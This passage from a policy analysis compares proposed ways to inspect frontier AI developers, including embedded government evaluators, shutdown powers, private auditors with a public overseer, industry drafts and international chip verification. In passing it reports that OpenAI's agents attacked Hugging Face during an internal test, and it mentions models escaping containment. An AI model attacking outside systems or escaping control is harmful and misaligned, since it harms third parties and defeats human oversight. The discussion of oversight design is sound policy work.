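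Gottheimer also argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. He is probably right about clearances, because some tests for weapons risks require classified knowledge. But an NSA review would be hard for outsiders to check.

### Government evaluators inside companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, would rely more on the government's own staff. They published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December.

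Hashim and colleagues explain that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. The Commerce Department's testing center could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

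Rep. Sara Jacobs argues for the bill by saying that no other industry polices itself. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she says Americans' safety should not depend on "a company's promise". Embedding evaluators would also prevent a developer from choosing them, withholding their fee or showing them only the model it planned to sell, and they would already be on site when a new model arrived.

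One precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long kept its own resident inspectors at nuclear plants and moves them on after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Moving AI evaluators between companies would be harder, because each developer would worry about what the evaluators had learned from its competitors.

The obvious objection is that the government has too few people. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI. Sending six government inspectors to each of the six companies in the White House Accord would cost about $11 million a year, assuming $300,000 per inspector in pay and overheads. That is roughly the whole budget of the Commerce Department's testing center, but very little compared with what the companies spend on training. Funding the inspectors would therefore be easier than finding 36 suitable people who prefer the job to working for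 the companies they inspect.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the bills, but they think its biggest problem is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic released a new generation of its best models roughly every two and a half months between June and November 2026. At that pace, it would release about seven more before the evaluators started work.

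Recruiting evaluators and writing standards will unavoidably take some time, but the Secretary of Commerce would get the power to halt models almost immediately. For a year and a half, the department could stop a release without the staff whose findings were supposed to inform that decision. The department showed in June how badly that can go. Congress could fix this timing problem fairly easily by requiring developers to admit evaluators as soon as the testing center has any to send.

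Another House bill would expand the government's power to halt AI systems much more than its ability to inspect them. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Officials would learn of incidents mainly from the companies, which would have 15 days to report them. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not have applied to the incident that helped prompt it, in which OpenAI's agents, using an unreleased model, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

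California may act before Congress. In autumn 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state put every major developer under continuing oversight by independent evaluators and gain the power to shut down a model in an emergency. He also proposed letting the state cap the computing power companies devote to automated AI research. These are only recommendations to a legislature that returns on 7 December. But in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin thinks they have a good chance of being adopted, because Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to continue the work. The state's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Wiblin expects companies would be unable to move their researchers out of the state quickly enough to escape the rules, though they could challenge them in court.

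### Private auditors under a public overseer

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues, who devised the AI Assurance Levels, proposed that private auditors inspect AI developers and that an "auditor of auditors" inspect those auditors, as the PCAOB inspects financial auditors.

A public body that rechecked only some of the auditors' work would need fewer experts than one that did the audits itself. If auditing every frontier developer took 200 specialists, rechecking a tenth of their work would take about 20, and a government might be able to hire 20 even if it could never hire 200. But those 20 would have to be at least as good as the auditors they checked, or the auditors would soon learn which mistakes went unnoticed. A developer could also still drop a strict auditor unless the law changed who chooses the auditor.

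White House officials have reportedly taken an interest in a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join it and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals. An AI version could set its own salaries and wouldn't depend on Congress for its budget. Because it would be the only inspector, developers couldn't choose a more lenient one.

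However, the members would have a great deal of influence over that inspector. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending one. An AI body funded by six developers would depend on each for a large share of its income. Brokers' self-regulation has also had embarrassing failures. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, and its examiners never exposed him, though they had no authority over the advisory business where he ran the fraud. A body that could examine only the models a developer sells could similarly miss problems in the models it doesn't sell.

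In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC reviews the decision, because a private body may not use government power without government supervision. A similar body for AI would probably need a public agency to review any decision to stop a release, and that agency would need enough technical staff to do so.

### What the developers propose

In a policy framework published in June 2026, OpenAI warned that recursive self-improvement will increase competitive pressure and create problems that existing institutions can't handle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which quotes the warning, calls this idea the "spine" of the framework. If OpenAI is right, testing models just before release would come too late, because a developer would already have used them to build the next ones.

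Fathom lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those converging on independent verification, but concedes that deciding what form it should take is harder. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It would require outside evaluators to assess developers, but would let the evaluators certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override state safety laws, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

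To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that the draft bill doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Suppose an order would cost $500 million in total, and the model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, which is more than the order would cost, but a judge who followed the draft closely might give more weight to the $500 million.

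After the June export controls, Anthropic had good reason to want a court involved, because a judge could have asked for the technical justification that the government never published. But an independent court can protect a company and still take account of the only specialists in the case. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary issue an order first and defend it afterwards, which seems better suited to an emergency.

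Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the draft's language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a much tougher plan. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the plan would require risk assessments before a company trains advanced models or uses them internally, and would let the government block models that testers find unsafe. Independent evaluators would work inside companies with "employee-like access". Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a stronger one, which would give evaluators several times as long as the three weeks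 SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Amodei reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. His best argument for a law is that it would make all companies wait, whereas a company that waits alone may fall behind less careful rivals.

The plan has critics on both sides. David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that a leading company wants rules that will protect it from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable because fixed costs burden small firms more. A $5 million audit is about 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company with $40 billion in revenue, and 10 percent for one with $50 million. Lawmakers can largely avoid this problem by exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does from most of its duties. Embedded evaluators and a compulsory wait would also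 burden the companies with the best models most, including Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar objects that the plan is too weak, and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

### Inspectors across borders

American law can't give inspectors access to laboratories in China. One proposal for international verification would link national bodies such as UK AISI and its American counterpart in a network with authority to pause development if its members agree that a model is too dangerous. Governments might accept a pause more readily if they knew that foreign competitors had to stop too, and the British and American institutes have already shown that they can test a model together within days. But UK AISI has no power to make even British companies stop, so each government would have to give the network power over its own developers. The governments with the most advanced developers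 would have the most to lose.

An international inspectorate for computing facilities would require less of national institutes, because its inspectors would check chips instead of judging models. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally record the weights of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check a sample of chips against the developer's account. If 1 percent of the chips in a facility had taken part in a secret training run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

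That calculation works only for chips the inspectors know about, and a government could hide some, as Iraq hid nuclear work from inspectors. Counting chips also can't show whether a model is dangerous, and developers need less computing power each year to reach the same level of ability. An inspectorate could verify a promise not to train models above a certain size, but most of developers' promises are about what their models can do, and someone would still have to test the models to check them.

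| Design | Who inspects | Who sets the standard | Who can compel access | Who pays | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom's IVO model | Competing licensed IVOs | Government | Nobody, since joining is voluntary | Developers | No certification, so no legal benefit |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Auditors, plus IVOs for the largest developers | Commerce sets minimum rules, IVOs propose methods | Commerce and attorneys general, through fines and court orders | Developers | Publicity, or an emergency order if danger is imminent |
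| MONITOR Act | Licensed IVOs | New Commerce regulator | The regulator, by withholding approval | Probably developers | No release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Government | Government | Probably taxpayers, unless Congress adds a fee | Commerce can block the model |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Commerce, with security agencies | Government | Probably taxpayers | Developer must generally follow NSA recommendations |
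| "Auditor of auditors" | Private auditors, whom a public body inspects | Auditors and the public body | Depends on the law behind it | Developers, ideally through a common fund | Depends on the law behind it |
| FINRA-style body | One private body | The body, with a public agency's approval | The body, as a condition of membership | Developers, through compulsory fees | Fines or expulsion, with appeal to the agency |
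| Anthropic's leaked draft | Self-certified evaluators | Mostly the evaluators | The statute requires an assessment | Developers | Commerce must persuade a court |
| Amodei's plan | Independent evaluators inside companies | Mandatory thresholds | Government | Unclear | Government can block the model |
| Network of national institutes | National institutes | Members jointly | Each member's government | Member governments | A pause, if governments enforce it |
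| Computing inspectorate | International inspectors | Treaty | Treaty, with the host government's cooperation | Member governments | Report to other governments, which decide what to do |
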